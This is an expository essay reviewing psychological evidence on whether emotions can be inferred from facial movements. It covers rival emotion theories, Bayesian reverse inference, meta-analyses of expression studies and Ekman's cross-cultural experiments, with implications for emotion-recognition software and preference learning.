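# Can AI infer human emotions? The scientific limits and what they mean for preference learning, manipulation and law

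## What it takes to infer an emotion from outward signs

Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from observable signs, such as facial movements, tone of voice, posture, heart rate or choice of words. An emotion recognition system is software that takes in signals about a person and outputs an emotion or emotional state. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far such inference can succeed, and lawmakers have begun to restrict the software. The question also matters to AI developers because of preference learning, in which an AI system estimates what people want from their choices, ratings or reactions. A smile may count as a sign that a user is satisfied, and the estimated emotion then becomes part of the reward, the number the system is trained to increase. This raises a worry about manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement,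 whether or not anyone intended it.

In a video job interview, an applicant's brows drop and draw together, her lips tighten, and software labels her "angry". The recruiter marks her down. The applicant was in some felt state, and her face moved, which is the outward sign. A camera and an algorithm turned that movement into a measured signal, a classifier attached an emotion word to the signal, and the recruiter made a decision based on that word. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. For example, the software may have tracked her brows perfectly but mistaken concentration on a hard question for anger. The Association for Psychological Science reported in *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) that some companies were experimenting with such software. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her co-authors commented there that it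 might detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning.

Anger is an emotion category, a group of emotional episodes that share a name but may otherwise differ a good deal. It includes both shouting at another driver and going cold and quiet in a meeting. Affect is broader. It is how pleasant or unpleasant (valence) and how activated or calm (arousal) a person feels, and everyone has some affect at every waking moment, emotional or not. Anger and fear are usually both unpleasant and activated, so a system that measures affect well may still confuse them. A self-report is a person's own statement of what they feel, while perceived emotion is what observers attribute to them. If a recruiter and a software system both call an applicant angry, they agree about perceived emotion, but she may not have felt angry.

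### Describing a face without interpreting it

Researchers who study faces need a way to record a scowl without calling it an angry expression. They use the term facial configuration for a pattern of facial movements described with no assumption about what it expresses. The standard notation is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, drawing largely on a catalogue by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. FACS divides visible movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to the contraction of a particular muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 1 raises the inner brow, and action unit 4 lowers the brows.

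Human coders train for many weeks and then work through video frame by frame. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the fullest review of the evidence on faces up to that date, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues put expert coders' agreement at close to 0.80 for individual action units. The coders list only movements. For instance, the scowl that many researchers propose as the expression of anger combines lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips (units 4, 5, 7 and 23). A separate scheme, EMFACS, assigns combinations of units to emotion categories, and researchers do not all assign the same ones. One recent proposal for anger drops the tightened lids and adds a raised chin and pressed lips. A system can therefore be excellent at FACS coding without being able to tell what anyone feels.

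### Why faces move

Basic emotion theory most directly justifies the interviewer's software. It holds that some emotions are evolved kinds, each with a typical outward expression. Ekman, its best-known proponent, wrote in 1980 that when someone feels an emotion undisguised, "his or her face appears the same no matter who that person is". Proponents allow for variation around the typical pattern, which they call a prototype. They attribute larger departures to something outside the emotion, such as deliberate suppression or display rules, the social norms about which feelings to show. If the theory is right, people should scowl often when they are angry and seldom otherwise, unless something interferes.

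The psychologist James Russell criticized that "unless" in *Debate*, a written exchange between rival theorists published by Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues (2015). He accepted that societies have display rules, but objected to researchers who invoke one only after the predicted facial expression has failed to appear, because no observation could then count against the theory.

Later versions of basic emotion theory differ somewhat from Ekman's. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defended the theory in the same exchange, wanted to retire the word "basic" and gave up the idea that every emotion has its own facial expression. They noted that people can communicate gratitude by touch but not by a distinct facial expression, and that a smile signals pride only together with a lifted head and an expanded posture. They still held that anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and surprise have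 distinct facial movements, but conceded that these vary with the individual and the context and are only weakly associated with felt experience.

Keltner and Alan Cowen have since gone further. In *Semantic Space Theory*, they and a co-author describe emotion as blends of more than 20 kinds, with no sharp boundaries between them. This breaks with older basic emotion theory, but they reject just as firmly the view that emotions reduce to valence and arousal plus learned concepts. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen and colleagues conclude that a test of six emotions is not a test of what facial expression can reveal in general. This is a fair point, and it limits what can be concluded from failures of the six-category model. But it is a weaker defense of products built on that model. In 2018, Microsoft's website advertised an interface that detected anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness,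 sadness and surprise, as well as a neutral state, and described these emotions as universally communicated by particular facial expressions.

*Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) summarises Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. According to the theory, the brain's primary job is to keep the body's internal systems in balance, and emotions are a consequence of that work. The brain builds each emotional episode from the current bodily state, the surroundings and concepts learned from past experience, so expressions of the same emotion should vary. An angry person facing an obstacle might do best to scowl, smile or laugh, depending on who is in the room, and Barrett and colleagues treat that variation as a meaningful part of the expression. The theory also predicts that the same scowl should occur in anger, confusion and concentration.

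Russell, who holds a related view called psychological construction, breaks an emotional episode into components and asks which of them moves the face. In his example, a woman meets a bear. Her heart races, she judges the bear dangerous, she looks for a way out, and her eyes widen. Russell guesses that looking for a way out widens her eyes. If so, the same search would widen them even if she were not afraid, and fear alone would not.

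Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view explains facial expressions without emotion, as moves in a social negotiation. A threat face conveys that the person may attack if the other does not change course, and its purpose is to make the attack unnecessary. What a facial movement conveys depends on the exchange it belongs to. If Fridlund asks his wife about the weather when she comes indoors and she scowls, the scowl conveys that the weather is lousy. On this view, facial expressions should follow audience and purpose more closely than private feeling. The debate's moderator, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, asked why anyone must choose, since a smile might convey both happiness and readiness to be friendly. Keltner and Cordaro similarly argued that intentions and feelings usually go together. Fridlund replied that he knew of no scientific method for confirming whether someone is happy,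 and that the claim about happiness therefore could not be checked.

Despite their polemics, both camps reject the idea that each emotion has exactly one facial expression. Keltner and Cordaro wrote in 2017 that no one-to-one correspondence exists between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion, and Barrett and colleagues quote the sentence with approval. Nor does Barrett's group call facial movements meaningless. A forum essay, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, argues that the dispute persists because the two set out to refute different claims. Ekman wanted to show that expressions are not pure convention, which requires only a correlation above zero between emotions and faces, while Barrett wanted to show that the match is not perfect, which requires only a correlation below one. The real figure lies in between, so both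 can claim to have succeeded.

Researchers still disagree about how large the variation is and where it comes from. Someone deciding whether to buy the interview software mostly needs to know its size, while anyone hoping to improve the software needs to know its source. If the variation is noise around a prototype, better cameras and added channels such as voice and posture should help. If Barrett is right, no amount of facial detail will be enough without knowledge of the situation and the person. Fridlund's view implies that "angry" is the wrong kind of label.

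### From a scowl back to anger

Reasoning from an outward sign to the state that may have caused it is a reverse inference. Its result is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another:

P(emotion | facial configuration), for example P(anger | scowl).

Experiments that provoke an emotion and film the face estimate the opposite quantity, P(scowl | anger), the chance that an angry person scowls. The two are easy to confuse and can be far apart. Bayes' theorem connects them:

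P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / [P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) + P(scowl | no anger) × P(no anger)]

Some invented figures illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose applicants are angry in 2% of interview minutes, and scowl in 30% of those minutes and in 5% of the others, when they are puzzled or thinking hard. In 1,000 minutes, they would scowl in 6 of the 20 minutes when they are angry and 49 of the other 980. They would therefore be angry in only 6 of the 55 minutes when they scowl, or about 11%. If they scowled in 90% of the minutes when they are angry, that share would rise only to 27%. Reducing scowls in the other minutes from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 38%.

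Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet to count as the expression of an emotion. Two of these are reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often the sign appears when the emotion is present, or P(scowl | anger) in the example. Specificity is how often the sign is absent when the emotion is absent, or 1 − P(scowl | no anger). To count as the expression of anger, a scowl must not also regularly accompany sadness, confusion, indigestion or an attempt to influence someone. Reliability and specificity have to be considered together, because the scowl of someone who scowls all day is a reliable sign of anger but not a specific one.

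Following earlier researchers, the review counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for the popular belief that faces reveal emotions, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Most experiments test only whether rates are better than chance, which is a much lower standard. Even strong rates can produce mostly wrong inferences when an emotion is rare. In the invented interview, where few applicants are angry, nearly three in four scowls come from applicants who are not angry, despite reliability of 90% and specificity of 95%.

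Generalisability is whether a finding holds across people, cultures and situations. Researchers test it with infants, people blind from birth and members of small, remote societies. They also need to know whether laboratory results hold in ordinary life. Validity is whether a measurement tracks the state it is said to measure. Even if study after study found that scowls consistently and uniquely accompanied the label "anger", researchers would still have to show that the scowling people were angry. Barrett and colleagues found that studies almost never address validity, and left it out of their own assessment of the evidence.

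### Why no measure settles what someone feels

To check whether scowls go with anger, a researcher needs some other way of knowing who is angry. Instruments can record heart rate or skin conductance without relying on anyone's opinion, but interpreting the readings takes judgment. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry, and it also rises in other emotions. Barrett and colleagues conclude from meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments) that no bodily measure or pattern of measures identifies an emotion category reliably and uniquely. Individual brain-scan studies find patterns for anger or fear, but these patterns fail to replicate in later studies.

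Researchers sympathetic to basic emotions interpret part of this evidence differently. Van Heijst and colleagues cite research that finds distinct bodily responses for subtypes of an emotion, such as anger that leads to withdrawal and anger in self-defence, and meta-analyses that report distinct though overlapping brain activity. These findings may prove important for theory, but they do not yet provide an instrument that could determine whether the applicant was angry.

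This research is also circular, because a scientist looking for the bodily signature of anger must first identify which participants are angry, usually by asking them or by assuming that a certain event makes people angry. That assumption can be wrong. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a cookie and then took it away. The babies scowled, and the researchers reported expressions of anger. Years later one of them, Joseph Campos, and his team concluded that such movements went with distress and unpleasantness more generally.

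Asking people what they feel is the most common method and in many settings the best one available, but it still relies on people's inferences about their own emotions. People can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some have a condition called alexithymia, which makes it very difficult to put feelings into emotion words. People may also have a reason to hide an emotion, as a job applicant does with anger. Observers can judge the emotion instead, but they rely on the same face, voice and situation as everyone else, so their judgements also capture only perceived emotion.

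Theoretical disagreement complicates the matter further, because the rival camps may be explaining different things. Van Heijst and colleagues conclude that basic emotion theories explain emotion and constructed emotion theory explains feeling, which they treat as separate. In an exchange published by Cordaro and colleagues, Fridlund objected that if a person can have an emotion without feeling it, as he took Keltner and Cordaro's revised theory to allow, then self-report can no longer confirm that the emotion is there.

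Self-report is still useful, and doctors treat pain largely on the patient's word. But its limits change what a reported accuracy means. When researchers find that a face and an emotion go together, they have found agreement between the face and somebody's judgement, whether the participant's, an observer's or the researchers' own. Researchers often call this agreement "accuracy". An accuracy score for the interview software would likewise measure how often its label matched one that a person had supplied.

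## How often felt emotions show in the face as predicted

Psychologists find out how often angry people scowl by running production experiments, which study the faces people make rather than how observers read them. They try to evoke an emotion, ask participants what they felt, and record what their faces did. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairly typical one with 148 Korean adults. Each participant sat alone at a laptop and watched clips from comedy shows, news broadcasts and YouTube while a webcam filmed their face. The researchers had chosen the clips to evoke joy, anxiety, sadness or no particular emotion. Afterwards participants looked at a screenshot from each clip and rated from 0 to 9 how much joy, sadness, disgust and fear or anxiety they had felt. Software scored the facial movements and combined them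 into one measure of positive expression and one of negative expression.

Participants reported feeling the emotion each clip was meant to evoke, with median ratings of 6.9 for joy, 7.0 for anxiety and 7.3 for sadness. The correlation between the emotion they reported and the emotion their faces showed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness. The correlation for sadness was too small to distinguish from chance with this many people. The median score for negative expression was almost the same during the sad clips as during the neutral ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger or more personal material might have produced visible sadness. They may be right, but participants rated their sadness at least as high as their joy, so weak feelings alone probably do not explain the difference.

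Experiments of this kind usually evoke only the most typical instances of an emotion, often without context, for example by showing a photograph or a short film clip. Researchers then report either the proportion of cases in which people who felt the emotion showed the predicted facial configuration, or the correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression.

### The average across experiments

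*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled the available experiments on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. In studies that used FACS to look for the full predicted expression, it appeared in an average of about 13% of emotional episodes. The average rose to 23% when the analysis also counted partial expressions and included studies that used other coding systems. The intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression had an average correlation of .30. Overall, disgust showed the closest match and surprise the weakest, and results varied from sample to sample.

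The gap between .13 and .23 comes largely from how much of an expression must appear for it to count. An angry person who only lowers her brows and tightens her lips has made a partial scowl, which only the looser count includes. That count is arguably fairer to basic emotion theory, which allows for variation around a prototype. But even .23 is near the bottom of the range that Barrett's review classifies as weak evidence, and .13 is below it.

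The averages have changed little as the researchers added studies. An earlier version of the analysis, which Barrett and colleagues describe, covered 47 studies and 3,599 participants and gave a rate of .19 and a correlation of .32. The rates for individual emotions ranged from .15 to .25, so no single emotion accounted for the low average. A larger version, with 76 studies and 4,487 participants, gave a rate of .22 and a correlation of .31, according to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021).

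Winning a judo match presumably evokes stronger emotion than watching a film clip in a laboratory. Barrett and colleagues discuss two field studies in which researchers looked for the Duchenne smile among judo winners. This smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many psychologists take it as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners showed one in the first study, all while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Whether athletes were facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they reported being, which roughly fits Fridlund's view of expressions as social moves.

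Conversation does not necessarily make negative emotions visible either. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) comes closer than most experiments to the setting of a video interview. Speakers reported clearly different levels of anger, sadness and joy depending on which of the three the researchers had tried to evoke, but the anger and sadness in their faces did not differ significantly between the conditions. Facial joy was lower only in the sadness condition. Speakers in the anger condition displayed about as much joy as those in the joy condition.

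### A large effect or a weak one

In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), the psychologists Witkower, Rule and Tracy looked at the same meta-analysis and calculated that the association between emotions and predicted expressions was as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It was also larger than 76% of the effects reported by earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. They saw this as robust evidence that emotions reliably occur with their predicted facial signals, whereas Durán and Fernández-Dols had concluded that the six emotions do not.

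Part of the disagreement is over the word "reliably". Durán and Fernández-Dols use it to mean that the expression appears most of the time when the emotion is present, which it does not. Their critics require only a dependable association, and there is one. A correlation of .30 across thousands of people is very unlikely to be due to chance, and most social psychologists would consider it a good result. But it is still a poor guide to individuals. If felt and displayed intensity both follow a bell curve and correlate at .30, and one picks two people at random, the person with the stronger feeling will also have the stronger expression about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

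Comparing the effect with others in social psychology therefore answers a different question from the recruiter's. Social psychologists mostly want to know whether two things tend to go together across a group, and even a modest tendency can matter a great deal for a theory. A recruiter who wants to label a particular applicant's emotion needs a tendency strong enough to rule out the alternatives.

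Witkower and colleagues also objected that the meta-analysis, in its main analysis of happiness, left out studies that researchers had described as studies of amusement. Amused people smile a lot, so including these studies would probably raise the figure for happiness. Whether they belong there depends on how broadly one defines happiness. A person can be happy about a medical result without finding anything funny, and an average that relies heavily on comedy clips might not apply to her.

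Their other complaint, about the exclusion of within-person designs, seems to me the more important one for technology.

These designs follow the same person through several episodes instead of comparing different people. Some people's faces move much more than others', which blurs comparisons between people but not comparisons of one person with herself. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis* found a within-person correlation between felt and shown emotion of 0.58 after points the player had won and 0.64 after points she had lost, about twice the average in the meta-analysis. However, the study measured only positive and negative expression, without separating anger from disappointment, and the researchers already knew who had won the point. A system that watches one user for months might benefit from this regularity, but interview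 software sees each applicant once and has no record of how her face usually behaves.

The two sides agree more on the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) cites researchers from both sides for the general view that the association between felt emotions and the predicted facial expressions is above chance but weak and variable.

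### The chance that a scowling person is angry

The measured rates make it possible to redo the reverse inference from the interview example with a real figure in it. Suppose that people show the full scowl in 13% of their angry moments, that 5% of all moments are angry, and that people also scowl in 3% of the other moments. The 13% is the average of Durán and Fernández-Dols for six emotions, which stands in here for anger. The 5% and the 3% are assumptions. Then:

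P(anger | scowl) = 0.13 × 0.05 / (0.13 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

Out of 10,000 moments, people would be angry in 500 and scowl in 65 of those. They would also scowl in 285 of the other 9,500. So they would be angry in 65 of the 350 moments when they scowled, or about 19%.

In this example, a scowl raises the chance of anger almost fourfold, from 5% to 19%. This is the robust association that Witkower and colleagues defend. Yet a system that labelled every scowler angry would be wrong about four times in five, and it would miss 435 of the 500 angry moments. The absence of a scowl would lower the chance of anger only slightly, from 5% to 4.5%.

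With the partial-expression figure of 23% and the same assumptions, the chance that a scowling person is angry rises to about 29%. But the assumptions would probably change. If a lowered brow and tight lips count as a scowl, more people who are reading small print or trying to remember a name will count as scowling too. If this looser definition doubled the rate of scowling in other moments from 3% to 6%, the chance of anger would drop to 17%, slightly lower than with the full scowl.

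The result depends heavily on how often people scowl when they are not angry, which is the number researchers know least about. Barrett and colleagues found that most published studies do not report it, so the meta-analyses they reviewed gave no overall figure for specificity.

A movement can be common during an emotion without being distinctive of it. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall events in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, such as pride, relief and tenderness. The participants told each story alone to a camera and later picked out the few seconds in which they thought they had shown the emotion most intensely. They turned their heads to the right in 96% of the clips about interest, but they also did so in most of the other clips, and the movement was only 6% more likely for interest than across the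 whole set.

Smiling was distinctive for eight of the 22 emotions, including amusement, where it appeared in 89% of clips and was 21% more likely than overall. Nine emotions had some other distinctive movement, such as a raised chin for determination. The remaining five, among them awe and admiration, had none that the researchers could detect. Manokara and colleagues call the effects small, and note that they would probably be larger in a comparison of positive and negative emotions. Their software coded 25 movements, but they used only the 10 on which it agreed well enough with a human coder, so they may have missed other distinctive movements.

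### Professional actors

Le Mau and colleagues studied professional actors, whose job is to make emotions believable. They used 604 photographs of 155 actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given each actor a detailed scenario to perform. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The actors had to portray the full complexity of the situation and were not told to display a particular emotion.

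The researchers asked 839 people to read the scenarios, without the photographs, and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. They used these ratings to sort the scenarios into emotion categories. Three trained coders separately recorded the action units in each face. The researchers then compared each pose with the configuration that basic emotion theorists predict for its category, using a match score:

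match = 2 × (action units in both) / (action units in the pose + action units in the prediction)

If a predicted scowl has four action units, an actor who used two of them plus two others would score 0.5. A perfect match scores 1.

For most categories the median score was below 0.4, which the researchers classed as weak. Happiness reached 0.50, and fear and surprise each reached 0.44. Awe scored highest at 0.63, but only two scenarios fell into that category. When portraying anger, the actors scowled about 30% of the time. More intense scenarios did not produce more of the predicted faces, as the average score across categories was 0.30 for the strongest scenarios and 0.32 for all of them.

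About half of the scowls belonged to scenarios about something other than anger. Le Mau and colleagues treat this as a measure of specificity, but it reflects the share of scowls that go with anger, which is a reverse inference and depends on how common anger is in the collection. Anger was the largest category, with 128 of the 604 scenarios. If the actors scowled in 30% of those, and the same number of times in the other 476 combined, they scowled in roughly 8% of the others. At the same rates, in a setting where only 5% of moments are angry, about one scowl in six would come from anger. This rough estimate is close to the invented example and requires fewer assumptions.

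In another analysis, the researchers used an algorithm to group scenarios by their full pattern of ratings instead of by familiar emotion words. Facial expressions were more consistent within some of these groups than within the standard categories, which fits the idea that expressions depend on the details of a situation. However, ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, so they are better treated as a suggestion for further research than as a new catalogue of expressions.

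The team also tested how the scenario affects observers' ratings. One group of 842 people rated the faces alone, and another group of 845 rated each face together with its scenario. The ratings of face and scenario together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median correlation 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). So observers who knew the scenario relied on it more than on the face, though they did not ignore the face. Anger was the only emotion for which the scenario did not have the larger effect. These ratings measure perceived emotion, and nobody knows what the actors felt.

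Acting is also an imperfect substitute for feeling because actors want an audience to understand them, which might make their faces clearer than ordinary ones. Still photographs also lose the timing of facial movements. The study is most useful as evidence against the claim that each emotion has one obvious face that a skilled performer would naturally choose.

In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019) asked 65 untrained volunteers to show the face they would normally make in six situations, such as smelling rotten kitchen waste or finding a kitten in a box they had thought was empty. According to the software that scored the faces, only happiness and surprise clearly came out as predicted. All six emotions came out clearly when the same volunteers copied photographs of the standard expressions, so they could make the predicted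 faces but did not choose them for most of the situations.

### Predicting the average viewer and predicting one person

The most impressive results in favour of reading emotion from faces come from a much larger study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of things such as births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes. Participants watched at home in front of a webcam, chose from 34 emotion words to describe what they felt, and rated how intense each feeling was. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, mostly in North America and Europe. The Japanese survey had only 61, who watched about 274 videos each.

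Human raters who had not seen the videos then described the emotions they perceived in each recording, and a neural network also scored each recording for emotions, using the pixels of the face. This gave 102 scores per recording. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict from these scores how people had reported feeling about a video, and tested it on videos left out of the training data.

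Predictions based on a single recording per video correlated with the average reported experience at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged the expressions of many viewers, the correlations rose to 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A model trained on all countries together achieved correlations above 0.9 for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise.

To see why averaging helps so much, imagine a video of a man slipping on ice. One viewer laughs, another winces, a third has seen it before, and a fourth rarely moves his face at all. Each reaction combines something the video tends to evoke in everyone with something particular to that viewer. In an average over many viewers, the particular parts largely cancel out and the common part remains. Cowen and colleagues estimated that one American's recording captured only 14.5% of the variation in expression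 that was relevant to predicting the average experience. For one Japanese viewer it was 3.1%. If s is the share that one viewer captures, the share for N viewers is:

share = N × s / (N × s + 1 − s)

Ten American viewers would capture about 63% and a hundred about 94%. For Japan the figures would be 24% and 76%.

The same arithmetic connects the low correlations with the high ones. Multiplying the group correlation of 0.70 by the square root of 0.145, which is 0.38, gives 0.27, almost exactly what the researchers found for single recordings in the United States. The calculation for Japan gives 0.14, which also matches. The individual and group results therefore describe the same relationship, with and without the differences between viewers. This also means that 0.70 and 0.80 are estimates for very large audiences. The videos averaged 14.5 recordings each from the English-language survey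 and 5.6 from Japan, and the researchers corrected statistically for these small numbers. By their formula, ten viewers would give a correlation of about 0.56 in the United States and 0.39 in Japan.

Both sets of figures concern how the average viewer felt about a video. Even the 0.26 does not measure how well a person's face predicted that same person's feelings, because the researchers compared each face with other people's reports. In a separate analysis of individuals, about 70% of the variation in reported experience that faces could explain was unique to the individual. This supports using faces as evidence of feeling, since it suggests that the differences between viewers include real differences in feeling, which averaging discards along with the noise. But the 70% is a share of an unknown total. The researchers could not determine how accurately faces predict individual experience,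 because they did not know how consistently people report their own emotions.

The conditions also favoured visible emotion. After people in a pilot study said they had held back their expressions, the researchers added an instruction to use the face expressively and "react in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings". Participants knew a camera was recording them and may have made the faces they thought suited the video. An applicant in an interview, or a customer on a support call, gets no such instruction and may have good reason to hide their feelings. Some of the researchers work for Google or for Hume AI, a company that sells technology for measuring emotional expression. The paper reports most of these limits, and the affiliations don't make its results wrong, but Hume AI has an interest in how people read them.

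Some emotions could not be told apart even in the averages. Participants' reports contained 21 distinguishable kinds of emotion, and faces separated at least 12 of them. Faces did not separate sadness from anger, or joy from relief. Software built on this evidence might detect that a film scene upset its audience but not whether they were sad or angry.

The model also failed when the researchers moved it between countries without adjustment. When they trained it on American faces, the correlation between its predictions and Japanese viewers' experience was only 0.01. Japanese participants generally moved their faces less, and when the researchers rescaled expressions to each country's usual intensity, the correlation rose to 0.67. Cowen and colleagues take this as evidence that expressions have similar meanings in both countries and differ mainly in strength. Developers therefore need to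 interpret the same small smile differently depending on how much a population, and presumably a person, usually smiles.

Cowen and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea that faces express specific emotions, but they write that their findings do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of underlying states, in the sense of a one-to-one match. Their results do support using faces to study audiences. A film studio could learn a good deal about which scenes amuse or disgust people by showing a trailer to several hundred willing viewers. A recruiter, however, has only one applicant to observe. Averaging over an hour of the applicant's video would smooth out passing movements, but if she habitually scowls when she concentrates, averaging would not remove the scowl.

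## Whether facial expressions mean the same across cultures

Microsoft's claim that particular facial expressions communicate emotions universally goes back to experiments that Ekman and others began in the 1960s. In most of them, people in different countries looked at photographs of faces and said which emotion they saw, so the experiments tested how people perceive emotion. The results still matter for software, because if people in different countries disagree about what a scowl means, a system trained on labels from one country will call scowls "angry" when people elsewhere would not.

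### Ekman's photographs

Ekman recalled in *Facial Expression and Emotion* (1993) that when he began to study faces in 1965, most psychologists considered the information they provided "mostly inaccurate, culture-specific, stereotypical". The anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell had looked for universal expressions and decided that there were probably none. He had seen people smile in both pleasant and unpleasant surroundings, and concluded that people learn expressions from their society, much as they learn its language.

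Ekman's team started with hundreds of photographs of actors whom the emotion theorist Silvan Tomkins had directed. They scored the muscle movements in each pose and kept only the pictures that matched their predictions for an emotion. According to Scientific American, Ekman explained that they concentrated on six emotions because some others, such as shame and guilt, have no obvious outward sign to study.

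Observers chose one word for each face from a short list. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen's 1969 results, including those from two small societies, the Fore of New Guinea and the Sadong of Borneo. The figures are the percentages of observers who chose the predicted word.

| Face | United States | Japan | Fore (tested in Pidgin) | Fore (tested in Fore) | Sadong |
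|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | 56 chose anger | 52 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Disgust | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | 26 chose sadness |

Guessing among six words would be right about 17% of the time. Most figures from the small societies are well above that but, except for happiness, well below the American figures.

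Agreement was much more even in literate countries. In *Facial Expressions* (1999), Ekman compiled studies from 21 of them by several independent teams. The majority chose the predicted word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. Ekman wrote that it would have counted against universality if most people in one country had called a face angry and most in another had called it afraid, and that no such case had occurred. The Fore results came close to such a case, because most Americans called the sad face sad and most of those tested in the Fore language called it angry. This doesn't count under the stricter test Ekman had set in 1993, which required at least 70% of each group to agree on its word.

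People in all 21 countries could have picked up the same expressions from films and magazines. Ekman therefore went back to the Fore and looked for people who had met few outsiders and had never seen a film, a photograph or a television. They couldn't read a list of words, so a translator told each person a short story, and the person pointed to the face that fitted it. In the sadness story, someone's child has died and he feels very sad. Adults chose among three photographs.

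This time the Fore did much better. Depending on the other two pictures, adults picked the expected face 86% to 100% of the time for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger, 69% to 87% for sadness and 77% to 89% for disgust. Guessing would give 33%. Fear was the exception. When the different sets of pictures are pooled, adults chose the fearful face about 75% of the time without a surprised face beside it, and about 41% with one. Children scored as high as adults or higher, which Penn State takes as support for an evolutionary explanation, but they chose between only two pictures, so guessing would give 50%.

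In a further test, Fore villagers showed how they would look in situations such as the death of a child, and Americans judged the recordings. The Americans recognised the intended emotions, but they too could not tell fear from surprise. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, still treats this test as a foundation of the case for universality.

These results persuaded people partly because other researchers, including two who doubted Ekman, obtained similar ones. Tomkins had been advising both Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, on similar studies without telling either about the other, and Izard found much the same agreement. The anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch thought Ekman was wrong. Heider learned Ekman's method and used it with the Dani of West Irian, whose language lacked words for some of the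 six emotions. Heider and Rosch's results were nearly identical to Ekman's.

Ekman and Friesen also studied spontaneous expressions. They used a hidden camera to film students in Tokyo and California watching unpleasant films, including one of surgery. When alone, the two groups made nearly the same facial movements at the same points. When a scientist in a white coat sat with them, the Japanese students smiled more and showed less negative emotion, which Ekman attributed to display rules. Fridlund objected that the researchers had never reported what the students said they felt. Ekman replied that the same display rules would have distorted those answers, and that earlier research had found similar bodily responses to the films in both countries. His reply is reasonable, but the study still lacks a direct check on what the students felt.

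### The short list of words

In 1994, Russell published a long critique of this research, objecting mainly to forced choice, in which observers must pick an emotion from the researchers' list. An observer who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled cannot say so if the list offers only anger, fear, disgust, sadness, surprise and happiness. The observer picks "anger" as the nearest word, and the researcher records a correct recognition. Barrett and colleagues report that when Carroll and Russell offered participants other possibilities in an experiment, the participants matched scowling faces with determination or puzzlement, and wide-eyed faces with hope.

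A list also lets people work by elimination, so someone who is sure of five faces out of six can get the sixth right without recognising anything in it. In *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015), Russell reports experiments that tested this by adding a meaningless word, "pax", to the list. After matching several standard faces with standard labels, both children and adults chose "pax" as the emotion shown by an unfamiliar face.

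The first of Ekman's two replies was that if the words on the list had nothing to do with the faces, observers would have disagreed, both within each country and between countries. Their agreement shows that the faces carry some meaning, which Russell had not disputed. He argued that people can match faces to words well above chance by judging only how pleasant and how activated a person looks, since the emotion words also convey pleasantness and activation.

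Ekman's second reply was to cite studies in which people chose their own words. Izard had run such studies in four Western countries, and other researchers had run them in Malaysia, including among the Temuan, an aboriginal group. Ekman particularly liked to cite one of Russell's own studies, in which Canadians, Greeks and Japanese freely described photographs of the six emotions. The most common answer matched the prediction in 17 of the 18 combinations of country and emotion. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) considered the objection answered and wrote that there now appeared to be agreement that some emotions have a universal expression.

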